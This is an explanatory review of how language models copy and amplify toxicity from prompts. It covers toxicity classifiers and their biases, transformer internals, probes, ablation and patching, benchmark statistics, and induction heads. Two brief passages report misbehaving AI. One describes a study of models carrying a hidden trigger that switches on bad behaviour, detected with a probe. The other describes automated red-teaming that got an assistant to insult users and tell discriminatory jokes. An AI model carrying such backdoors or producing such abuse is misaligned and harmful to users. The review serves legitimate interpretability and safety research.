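# How language models copy and amplify toxicity from prompts: proposed mechanisms and the evidence from probes

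## Toxic prompts, toxic continuations and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that takes an opening passage, the prompt, and writes the text that follows, the continuation. When the prompt contains insults, slurs or threats, the continuation tends to contain them too, sometimes in greater number. Researchers call such language toxic, meaning roughly that it would drive people out of a discussion. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this pattern in five models in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, and the prompts they released have become a common test for it. It is less clear what produces the pattern inside a model. The model may repeat words from the prompt, carry its hostility forward in a more general form, or write as the kind of person who would have written the prompt. More than one of these explanations could be true.

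A mild example helps to keep them apart. Suppose the prompt is "Only an idiot parks across two spaces, and my neighbour". The continuation could be "is that idiot, every single night", "is a selfish clown who does it every night" or "has promised to move the car this afternoon".

A mechanism that copies words would be enough to explain "that idiot" but not "selfish clown", which is hostile like the prompt but uses words that don't occur in it. Neither continuation is certain, because a model usually gives some probability to the calm continuation as well.

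When copying is measured over many prompts, it means that the continuation's toxicity rises and falls with the prompt's, whichever words make it toxic. This definition covers both of the hostile continuations. Amplification means that the continuation is more toxic than a baseline, which can be the prompt itself or what people would write. Compared with the prompt, "selfish clown" might count as amplification and "that idiot" probably would not. The result can be different when the baseline is what people would write. If one person in ten would finish the sentence with an insult and the model does so half the time, the model amplifies toxicity even if none of its continuations is harsher than the prompt.

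### Why the prompt's tone should matter

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes. The software picks one, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, developers feed the model a large amount of human writing and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A base model has had only this training, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to be less abusive.

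Human writing keeps its tone to some degree. Quarrels tend to continue as quarrels, and encyclopedia articles rarely turn to insults. A model that ignored tone would give insults too little probability in a quarrel and too much in an encyclopedia article, and training would penalise both errors. So we should expect the prompt's tone to have some influence on a model trained only to predict text.

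Gehman and colleagues found signs of this even without a prompt. One of their five models, CTRL, is given a code at the start of its text that specifies the kind of source to imitate. It generated markedly less toxic text with the code for Wikipedia than with the code for web links. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model whose training corpus of books was high in toxicity, needed fewer samples than the others to produce something toxic. Gehman and colleagues took these results to suggest that models acquire toxicity from their training text. But when they gave CTRL real prompts, the words of the prompt had more influence than the Wikipedia code, which made little difference.

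The same researchers split human-written sentences in half and found a slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity of the two halves. Usually only one half was toxic. They had chosen the sentences to fill four equal bands of toxicity, so the result may not hold for web text in general. Still, it makes it harder to assume that models that strongly copy toxicity within a sentence are simply imitating people.

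### What a toxicity score measures

Reading thousands of continuations by hand is slow and unpleasant, so most of this research relies on classifiers that give each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The usual one is the Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably make others leave the conversation. Researchers commonly count a text as toxic when it scores above 0.5.

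Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments half of which were toxic, a mixture unlike any real body of text. They argue that the score reflects the classifier's confidence under that assumed even split, and doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is or how many readers would call the text toxic. If they are right, a continuation that scores 0.8 after a prompt that scores 0.4 is one the classifier is more confident is toxic, not one that is twice as toxic.

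Perspective's scores agree fairly well with human judgments, but less well on machine-written text. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* reports a correlation of 0.83 between Perspective's scores and the judgments of three of its own researchers on 100 web documents. On 100 texts by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation was 0.65. These are small samples with few judges, but the drop matters because machine-written text is what studies of copying most need to score.

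The classifier also has biases, several of which could distort a measurement of copying. It relies on surface cues such as swearwords and identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Later studies found that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hatred that avoids hateful words. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If a prompt in African-American English leads to a continuation in the same dialect, both may get inflated scores, and the model will appear to have copied toxicity when it has copied a dialect.

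Perspective also errs in the opposite direction because it scores each text in isolation. "And so are the rest of them" is an attack if it follows an insult but looks harmless by itself, so a study that scores only the continuation will miss it.

Jigsaw has retrained the classifier over the years, often without notice, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts from *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* in February 2023, and the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the output of 37 models on a public benchmark, which produced 24 changes of rank on its main toxicity measure. Retraining is a particular problem for research on copying, which compares the prompt's score with the continuation's. When Pozzobon and colleagues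 rescored the continuations but kept the old labels for the prompts, models looked less toxic than when they rescored both. A study that mixes versions in this way may understate the effect of toxic prompts.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to recheck a published score or give new text a comparable one, though Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw labelled, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Open "guard" models take their definition of harm from a written policy, so their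 results depend on who wrote the policy.

### From tokens to word probabilities

A toxicity score describes only the prompt and the continuation. The two hostile continuations about the neighbour might get similar scores even though they seem to need different mechanisms, and telling those mechanisms apart requires some knowledge of how the model computes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. In GPT-2 medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2 that researchers on toxicity have often dissected, the list has 1,024 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in this model. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer works by addition:

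h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(ℓ) is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so whatever an early layer adds stays available unless a later layer cancels it.

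An attention head moves information between positions. At each position t it assigns a weight A(t,s) to every position s up to and including t; the weights add up to 1. It then mixes what it finds there and adds the result at t:

output at t = W_O · Σ A(t,s) · W_V · h(s)

The model learns the matrices W_V and W_O in training. W_V selects which part of the information at s to take, and W_O puts it into a form that later layers can use. The attention weights come from a separate calculation, which compares a "query" vector at t with a "key" vector at s. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to and what information it moves from them are independent and can be studied separately.

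An MLP layer has no sum over positions. It transforms the hidden state at each position without access to any other:

m = W₂ · σ(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

The function σ lets strong signals through and suppresses weak or negative ones, so the layer can respond to combinations of features and write new ones into the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention moves information across the text and MLP layers transform it and retrieve stored knowledge.

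For the parking prompt, the model computes the first token of the continuation from the hidden state at the last token, "neighbour", which is a neutral word. If "idiot" makes an insult more likely there, attention heads must have carried information forward from it, either directly or through the tokens in between. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream, and that only attention heads have access to earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Earlier insults in a prompt would have no effect on its prediction.

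It is not yet known what information the heads carry. They could carry the identity of the word "idiot", or a signal of hostility that an MLP layer had already computed at that position. In the second case, later MLP layers working at "neighbour" would turn the signal into a preference for abusive words. The architecture permits both, and evidence that attention matters does not show which is correct.

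The last step turns the final hidden state into probabilities. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with L for the last layer, it is

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h(L)))

LN rescales the hidden state. W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying that row by the hidden state gives the token's raw score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Since the final hidden state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) builds on this property, which lets researchers work out how much each head and each MLP layer contributed directly to the score of a given swearword.

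### Probes, directions and interventions

All such work requires access to a model's hidden states, which outsiders have only if the developer has published the model. Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models, and applying it to current commercial systems is an extrapolation.

The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher runs many texts with known toxicity scores t through the model, records the hidden state h at some layer, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

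t̂ = w·h + b

comes as close as possible to t. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. If t̂ follows t on texts that played no part in the fitting, then information about toxicity is present in that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium. They used 561,808 online comments with the labels toxic or non-toxic, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each comment, and fitted a probe for the label. It was right on 94 per cent of the comments they had kept aside, although what such a figure is worth depends on further checks. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, have since examined more than 20 models, relating their internal states to the toxicity of what they write.

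The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states: moving along it raises the predicted toxicity. Another way to get a direction needs no fitting. One averages the hidden states for toxic texts, averages those for non-toxic texts, and subtracts:

r = mean(h | toxic) − mean(h | non-toxic)

The projection of a new hidden state h onto this direction, h·r, measures how far the state lies towards the toxic side. Barez and colleagues describe the same construction for refusal, where r separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers.

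A direction can separate two kinds of text well without being the one the model uses. In an example from the survey by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others studied models with a hidden trigger that switched on bad behaviour. They built a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to a general question about doing something dangerous, which had nothing to do with the trigger, and it separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Their explanation was that the two groups of hidden states lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a direction is good enough for detecting triggered prompts, but its accuracy gives no reason to think that the model uses that particular direction in its computation.

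Finding out which parts a model depends on requires changing them. Ablation removes a part and compares the output before and after. Ablating an attention head can mean setting its output to zero. Ablating a direction means subtracting the hidden state's component along it, so h becomes h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is the unit vector in that direction. If continuations become less toxic but otherwise stay normal, the model depended on that part for the toxicity. They have to stay normal because damaging a model can also lower toxicity by making it write nonsense. If ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the part, since transformers often hold the same information in several places and other components may compensate.

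In an experiment close to ablation, Lee and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the probe's direction from the last layer of GPT-2 medium while it generated text. On prompts chosen to produce extremely toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.56. Shifting the last layer along this direction therefore changes what the model writes. But that layer feeds almost directly into the token scores, and the tokens furthest along the direction are mostly obscenities. The subtraction lowers their scores regardless of what raised them, so the result provides little evidence of how the prompt had done so.

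Activation patching runs the model on the hostile prompt and on a matched calm one, such as "Only a visitor parks across two spaces, and my neighbour". The researcher copies an internal value from the hostile run, such as one attention head's output at "neighbour", into the same place in the calm run. If insults become likely, that value was enough to produce the effect, given everything else in the calm run. Patching from calm to hostile tests whether the hostile value was needed.

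A patch can have the expected effect even when the patched component doesn't carry the instruction being tested. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied arithmetic and similar tasks in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, removing five attention heads badly damaged answers to sums about clock times, and the heads' outputs contained readable information about the task. Restoring the most important head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. These results suggested that the head carried the instruction to add, so Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that went with the addition prompt by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head had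 carried the general context of its prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

The same mistake is easy to make with insults. A patch from a hostile prompt may carry over the prompt's topic, informality or agitation, any of which could make rude words more likely. A fair test would also patch from a prompt that is just as informal and agitated but not hostile, and compare the effects of the two patches.

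The gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses is widest for probes, because they involve no intervention. A model processing "Only an idiot parks across two spaces" will probably represent the insult somewhere, whatever it goes on to write. If one model produces all three continuations about the neighbour by different random draws, its hidden states over the prompt are identical in each case, so a probe on those states gives the same reading before "that idiot" as before the promise to move the car. That reading may well be high, but a researcher can learn whether it has anything to do with how often the insults appear only by altering those states and sampling the continuations again.

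## How much toxicity models copy and whether they add to it

Most measurements of how much toxicity models copy come from one dataset and one scoring method, and the claim that models also add toxicity depends heavily on both.

Gehman and colleagues took the 100,000 sentences in this dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers picked 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity. The first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens long, is the prompt, and the second half is what a person wrote next.

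RealToxicityPrompts tested five models by generating 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and recording the highest toxicity score among them. The average of these highest scores over all prompts is the expected maximum toxicity (EMT). GPT-3, by far the largest of the models at 175 billion parameters, had an EMT of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic prompts. The other four models had similar scores, from 0.71 to 0.78 after toxic prompts and from 0.49 to 0.58 after non-toxic ones. For half of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations was toxic.

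Both measures describe a model's worst behaviour, and both rise with the number of tries, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. When GPT-2 wrote without any prompt, its EMT was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, though nothing about the model had changed. A replication gives an idea of how rare the toxic continuations are. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew a single continuation per prompt from GPT-2 and found that 4.2 per cent were toxic. The 2020 figure for the same model, for at least one toxic continuation in 25 after a non-toxic prompt, was 48 per cent. (The comparison is rough, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective in between.)

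Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five models to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase such as "full of". Since a model can produce toxicity when the prompt has none to copy, showing that models copy toxicity requires comparing prompts with different levels of it.

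### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared toxicity with and without prompts across DeepMind's Gopher family, which ranges from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and the increase was greater in larger models, levelling off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, the models' toxicity was low, slightly below that of their training text, and did not grow with size. The larger models therefore matched the prompt more closely, whether it was hostile or mild, without becoming more toxic in general.

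*GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, also reports that the toxicity of a continuation closely follows that of its prompt. It connects this with the more general observation that large models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts and repeat phrases from them.

These trends also appear in average scores, not only in the worst continuation. *GLM-130B* (2022) averaged the toxicity scores of 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, and the average rose with the prompt's toxicity for both GLM-130B and GPT-3. The multilingual benchmark *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of prompts and of individual continuations in base models, which is strong given how much single continuations vary by chance.

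### Which kinds of toxicity models copy

Waldis and colleagues repeated the test on six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, using 22,000 of the prompts and 25 continuations of each. They scored six attributes separately: general toxicity, profanity, insults, sexually explicit language, attacks on people's identity, and threats. Averaged over the six, EMT was 0.61 for toxic prompts and 0.25 for the others. For general toxicity alone, the attribute the 2020 study measured, it was 0.67 and 0.38. Both figures are lower than GPT-3's, but changes to Perspective could explain some or all of the difference.

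They measured copying as the correlation between a prompt's toxicity score and the highest score among its 25 continuations. The correlation was 0.27 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among the rest. Splitting the prompts into two groups narrows the range of scores in each, which usually weakens a correlation, so these values are compatible with the 0.65 from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*.

Waldis and colleagues also asked whether it matters if the toxicity sits in a single word. They scored every word w of a prompt by itself, took the highest of these scores, and subtracted the score t of the whole prompt:

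ζ = max t(w) − t(prompt)

They call ζ word sensitivity. In "Only an idiot parks across two spaces", "idiot" might score 0.9 alone and the whole sentence 0.7, so ζ would be 0.2. A threat such as "I know where you park at night" has no alarming word. If its highest-scoring word scored 0.05 and the whole sentence 0.4, ζ would be −0.35. Averaged over the dataset, ζ was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language, and near zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats.

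The table gives their results for toxic prompts. The third column comes from subtracting the published gap from the model's score.

| Attribute | Models, worst of 25 | One human continuation | Gap | Correlation between the halves of human sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.63 | 0.27 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| General toxicity | 0.67 | 0.32 | +0.35 | −0.03 |
| Insult | 0.57 | 0.28 | +0.29 | −0.03 |
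| Sexually explicit | 0.67 | 0.39 | +0.28 | 0.17 |
| Identity attack | 0.55 | 0.35 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| Threat | 0.54 | 0.41 | +0.13 | 0.18 |

Waldis and colleagues conclude that models are more toxic, and exceed people by more, when single words carry the toxicity. The table supports this only loosely. Insults have lower word sensitivity than sexually explicit language but a slightly larger gap between models and people. The gap is larger for profanity than for threats, but more than half of that difference arises because people's continuations scored 0.14 higher for threats than for profanity, while the models' scored only 0.09 lower. The correlations with the prompt are nearly the same, at 0.26 for profanity and 0.25 for threats. Using the most toxic of 25 continuations may also favour the pattern, because one word is enough for a high profanity score, while a threat needs several words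 that fit together.

### Models trained to follow instructions

Models copy hostile prompts much less after instruction tuning. In the tuned versions of the six models, EMT fell to 0.33 after toxic prompts and 0.09 after non-toxic ones. The correlation with the prompt's toxicity fell to 0.11 among toxic prompts but rose to 0.52 among non-toxic ones, so the tuned models still responded to small differences between mild prompts but largely stopped responding to differences between hostile ones. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* shows the same pattern in models trained on people's preferences between answers, with a correlation of 0.43 for prompts of low toxicity and 0.16 for prompts of high toxicity.

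The tuned models differ a good deal, with an EMT after toxic prompts of 0.21 for Llama-2-Chat and 0.42 for OLMo-Instruct. Some of their improvement over the base models comes from stock phrases like "as a helpful assistant", which dilute the rest of the text. When Waldis and colleagues removed continuations with such phrases, toxicity rose a little but stayed below that of the base models. Llama-3.1-Instruct's score for insults also varied by up to 0.09 in either direction across four ways of asking it to complete a text.

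In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) found a smaller improvement with prompts from the *DecodingTrust* benchmark (2023). After toxic prompts, EMT was 0.84 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.86 and 0.66. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because their definition of EMT is loose and they scored general toxicity, whereas Waldis and colleagues averaged six attributes. They also read some of the highly toxic continuations and found that the kind of toxicity, such as insults or profanity, often carried over from the prompt, while its severity followed no clear pattern.

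*DecodingTrust* reports an expected maximum toxicity below 0.13 for the commercial chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after non-toxic prompts. Only about 1 per cent of these prompts produced a toxic continuation at least once in 25 tries, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their scores can't be used as estimates for current systems.

Completing a hostile sentence is a different task from answering a hostile person. The Gopher researchers tested how models answer by presenting the prompts as a user's messages in a conversation. They began the conversation with a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, and did no further training. Larger models were no more toxic than small ones, and mostly slightly less so, except after the most toxic prompts. In parallel work, however, researchers used Gopher itself to generate hostile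 questions that got the same assistant to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes.

### The worst of 25 against one person

Waldis and colleagues measure amplification against human writing and conclude that models "replicate and amplify toxicity more than human language." Their main evidence is that, after toxic prompts, the base models' EMT was 0.27 higher than the score of the human continuation.

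The trouble is that EMT takes the worst of 25 continuations, and the dataset has only one human continuation per prompt. Suppose a person and a model have exactly the same habits, so that 3 per cent of what either writes after a given prompt is toxic. The chance that 25 draws include at least one toxic text is

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53

The model will appear to produce something toxic 53 per cent of the time and the person 3 per cent, because the model is judged on 25 continuations and the person on one. This difference also distorts the scores. If toxic continuations score 0.8 and all others 0.1, a single continuation averages 0.12 and the worst of 25 averages 0.47. The resulting gap of 0.35 between two identical writers is as large as the gap for general toxicity in the table.

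The true gap may not be zero, and could even be negative, depending on how much continuations of the same prompt vary. The human continuations in the dataset average 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the worst of 25 picked at random would very probably score higher than the models' 0.67. This overstates the worst human score for a single prompt, because continuations vary more across prompts than within one, but it still shows that we can learn little from a gap of this kind.

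Taking the highest of 25 toxicity scores also inflates the copying gap. A prompt may make a toxic continuation more likely without producing one on a single try. The highest of 25 scores reflects that risk more reliably than a single score does, so it will correlate better with the prompt's toxicity even if prompts influence people and models equally.

A smaller problem is that Perspective's scores seem to rise with sentence length. *GLM-130B* noted this and scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation. The human continuations in RealToxicityPrompts average 12 tokens, while the models of 2020 wrote up to 20.

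### Selecting sentences before splitting them

The human baseline also has a problem. *GLaM* reports that human continuations become slightly less toxic as the prompt becomes more toxic, and attributes this to how Gehman and colleagues selected whole sentences across the range of toxicity. Toxicity is often in one part of a sentence, and in this dataset it tends to come late.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the selection matters. In an imaginary language without copying, each half of a sentence is toxic 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other half. If a sentence counts as toxic when either half is, about 19 per cent of sentences are toxic. A dataset is then selected from this language so that half its sentences are toxic, as in RealToxicityPrompts. In the dataset, the second half is toxic 10 per cent of the time after a toxic first half and 32 per cent of the time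 after a non-toxic one, because many sentences with a non-toxic first half were included only for their toxic second half. The selection changes the correlation between the halves from zero to −0.22.

The same calculation can be done assuming that people do copy toxicity. If the second half is toxic 22 per cent of the time after a toxic first half and 9 per cent of the time after a non-toxic one, the correlation is about 0.13 in the language and −0.08 in the dataset, the value Gehman and colleagues found. Real scores are not simply toxic or non-toxic, so 0.13 is not an estimate of how much people copy, but the calculation shows that a slightly negative correlation in this dataset is compatible with people copying toxicity to a fair degree.

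The results of Waldis and colleagues fit this account. For general toxicity, subtraction gives an average human score of 0.32 after toxic prompts and 0.39 after non-toxic ones, the same reversal as in the invented example. The last column of the table also supports it. Gehman and colleagues selected sentences by general toxicity, which correlates closely with profanity and insults, and for all three attributes the scores of the two halves of human sentences are almost uncorrelated. Sexually explicit language, identity attacks and threats are only weakly related to the other attributes, so the selection should have distorted them less, and their correlations are 0.17 to 0.19. These three may be more persistent by nature, but if selection explains the difference, people also copy toxicity in ordinary text.

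Selection should have little effect on the human scores after toxic prompts, because a toxic first half is usually enough to make the whole sentence toxic. It mainly raises the human scores after non-toxic prompts, which probably explains why the models' worst continuation of 25 scored 0.03 below the single human one after those prompts. Selection also widens the difference between models and people in how closely they follow the prompt, which Waldis and colleagues put at 0.30 for toxic prompts and 0.32 for non-toxic ones. The main problem with the 0.27 gap in toxicity is that it compares the worst of 25 model continuations with a single human one.

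### Fairer comparisons

Ennen, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese*, happened to remove the two problems one at a time. They first translated RealToxicityPrompts into Traditional Chinese, had models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters write one continuation per prompt, and compared it with the one human continuation. The models' continuations were less toxic than the human ones after mild prompts, but became more toxic much faster than the human ones as the prompts' toxicity increased. The steeper rise therefore doesn't depend on taking the worst of 25 continuations, though it may still depend on the selection of sentences, which was unchanged.

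They then collected comments from the "trending" section of Dcard, a Taiwanese forum, without choosing them by toxicity, and split each at its first punctuation mark. This left 231 pairs of prompts and continuations. Here the human continuations also became more toxic as the prompts did, and they were more toxic than the models'. Ennen and colleagues suspect that toxicity tends to come near the end of these comments, which would raise the human scores. The sample is also small, and the models are small by today's standards. Still, in this comparison, which avoids both earlier problems, the models copied toxicity but were not more toxic than people.

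The evidence that models copy toxicity from prompts is strong. It holds for single continuations and for averages, in several languages, and is clearest in base models. Comparisons between models, including the closer matching in larger models and the drop after instruction tuning, are also reliable because every model in a study gets the same prompts and the same number of tries. It is still unclear whether base models amplify toxicity more than people do.

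Researchers could improve the comparison in two ways without any new text. First, they could compare the average score of a model's 25 continuations with the average score of single human ones, because extra tries don't push up an average as they do a maximum. Waldis and colleagues have already scored all 25. Second, they could weight each band of sentences by how common it is on the web, which would largely correct for how the sentences were selected. Comparing worst cases would take more work. Many people would have to continue the same prompt at the same length as the model, and the same version of the classifier would have to score both the human and model text.

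A comparison with human continuations would still depend on who wrote them. In RealToxicityPrompts, the same person wrote both halves of each sentence and knew what they meant to say. A model has only the first half, as would a stranger asked to finish the sentence, and strangers may copy its tone more or less than the original writer did.

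## Copying words from the prompt

A model that reuses words from its prompt will repeat insults from the prompt, even if no part of the model is specific to toxicity. Gehman and colleagues suggested this as a possible mechanism in 2020. They counted swearwords in prompts and in GPT-2's continuations and found a weak positive correlation (0.169). Most continuations probably contain no swearwords, which limits how strong the correlation could be. Mentions of social groups showed a similar pattern, as expected if the model copies words of every kind. These counts can't show whether GPT-2 repeated the prompt's swearwords or added new ones.

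### How an induction head works

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in small transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in models of many sizes. The mechanism completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then the next time A occurs, B becomes more likely:

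[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Suppose the model has already added two words to the parking prompt, so the text reads "Only an idiot parks across two spaces, and my neighbour is an". If every word is one token, A is "an" and B is "idiot". The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it and adds the previous token's identity to the residual stream. The hidden state at "idiot" then encodes that the previous token was "an".

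The induction head is in a later layer. At the final "an", its query vector matches the key vectors of positions whose preceding token was "an". The only such position is "idiot", so most of the attention weight goes there. The head's matrices W_V and W_O then raise the logit of "idiot". Without the earlier head, the later head could attend from the final "an" to the first "an" but could not locate the word after it, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models and none in one-layer models.

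If "idiot" had a probability of 2 per cent at this point and the head adds 2 to the word's logit, softmax multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 13 per cent. If the model then writes "idiot", the pattern matches again at the next token and makes "parks" more likely, then "across". Induction heads therefore tend to reproduce whole passages once a match has begun.

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again, whatever the two tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads using sequences of random tokens that appear twice. A head qualifies if, when a token repeats, it attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and raises that token's logit. Such a head would copy "idiot" from a hostile prompt as readily as "visitor" from a calm one.

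Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ablated more than 50,000 heads. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves. Olsson and colleagues consider it well supported that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of every size, but they treat the claim that these heads account for most of it in large models as a hypothesis.

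A strict induction head can copy little from a short prompt because it needs a token to recur. If a prompt ends with "neighbour" and the word hasn't appeared earlier, the head has nothing to match when the model begins to write. After prompts as short as those in RealToxicityPrompts, the first tokens to recur will often be words like "the" or "an". The head could then copy an insult that came directly after such a word, but it could copy one in the middle of an unusual phrase only after the model had repeated part of that phrase.

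### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version of the mechanism, where earlier tokens only need to resemble the current ones. If the model had written "my neighbour is a" instead of "is an", a strict head would find no match. A looser one might treat "a" as close enough to "an" and promote a word similar to "idiot", such as "fool". *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looked for semantic heads in InternLM2-1.8B, a small open model.

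In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of heads that copy whole words. They studied four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used names that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, a name, and then the same random string again, so the name was the expected continuation. They took each head's output at the end of the repeated string and patched it into a run with different earlier text, then measured the probability of the name's *second* token. A head that copied only the next token should not raise this probability, so an increase suggested that the head had carried the whole name.

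The heads that did this, called concept induction heads, were mostly different from the ones that copied single random tokens. They also attended to a different place, the last token of a word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues separated the two kinds of copying by ablating attention heads. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the heads that copy single tokens made the model fail at repeating nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words or give their synonyms. Ablating the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either set of heads can do it. When the researchers ablated 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Two other models behaved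 similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

If concept heads operate on insults, then copying could produce "moron" or "fool" after a prompt that contains only "idiot". That would make word copying harder to distinguish from a general tendency to continue in a hostile tone, because a head that transfers the meaning of "idiot" also transfers some of its contempt. But the synonym task included examples that showed the model what to do, whereas a toxic prompt gives the model no cue to produce synonyms. A concept head also would not easily explain "selfish clown", since "idiot" does not mean selfish.

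### Heads that copy false answers

Induction can also work by category. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied models that imitate wrong answers in their prompts, which they present as a case of harmful imitation. Their experiments used false labels, not toxic text.

Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and then a new item to classify. The labels in a prompt were either all correct or wrong in a consistent way, so that every vegetable might be labeled "sport". With 40 examples, the wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by an average of 28 percentage points. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the same wrong label that the examples used, so it was copying them and not just making random errors.

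Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where this happens in the network. They multiplied the hidden state after each layer by the unembedding matrix W_U and read off which label the model would choose if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. From a "critical layer" on, which was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for nearly all tasks, accuracy improved with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to misleading prompts than running the whole model.

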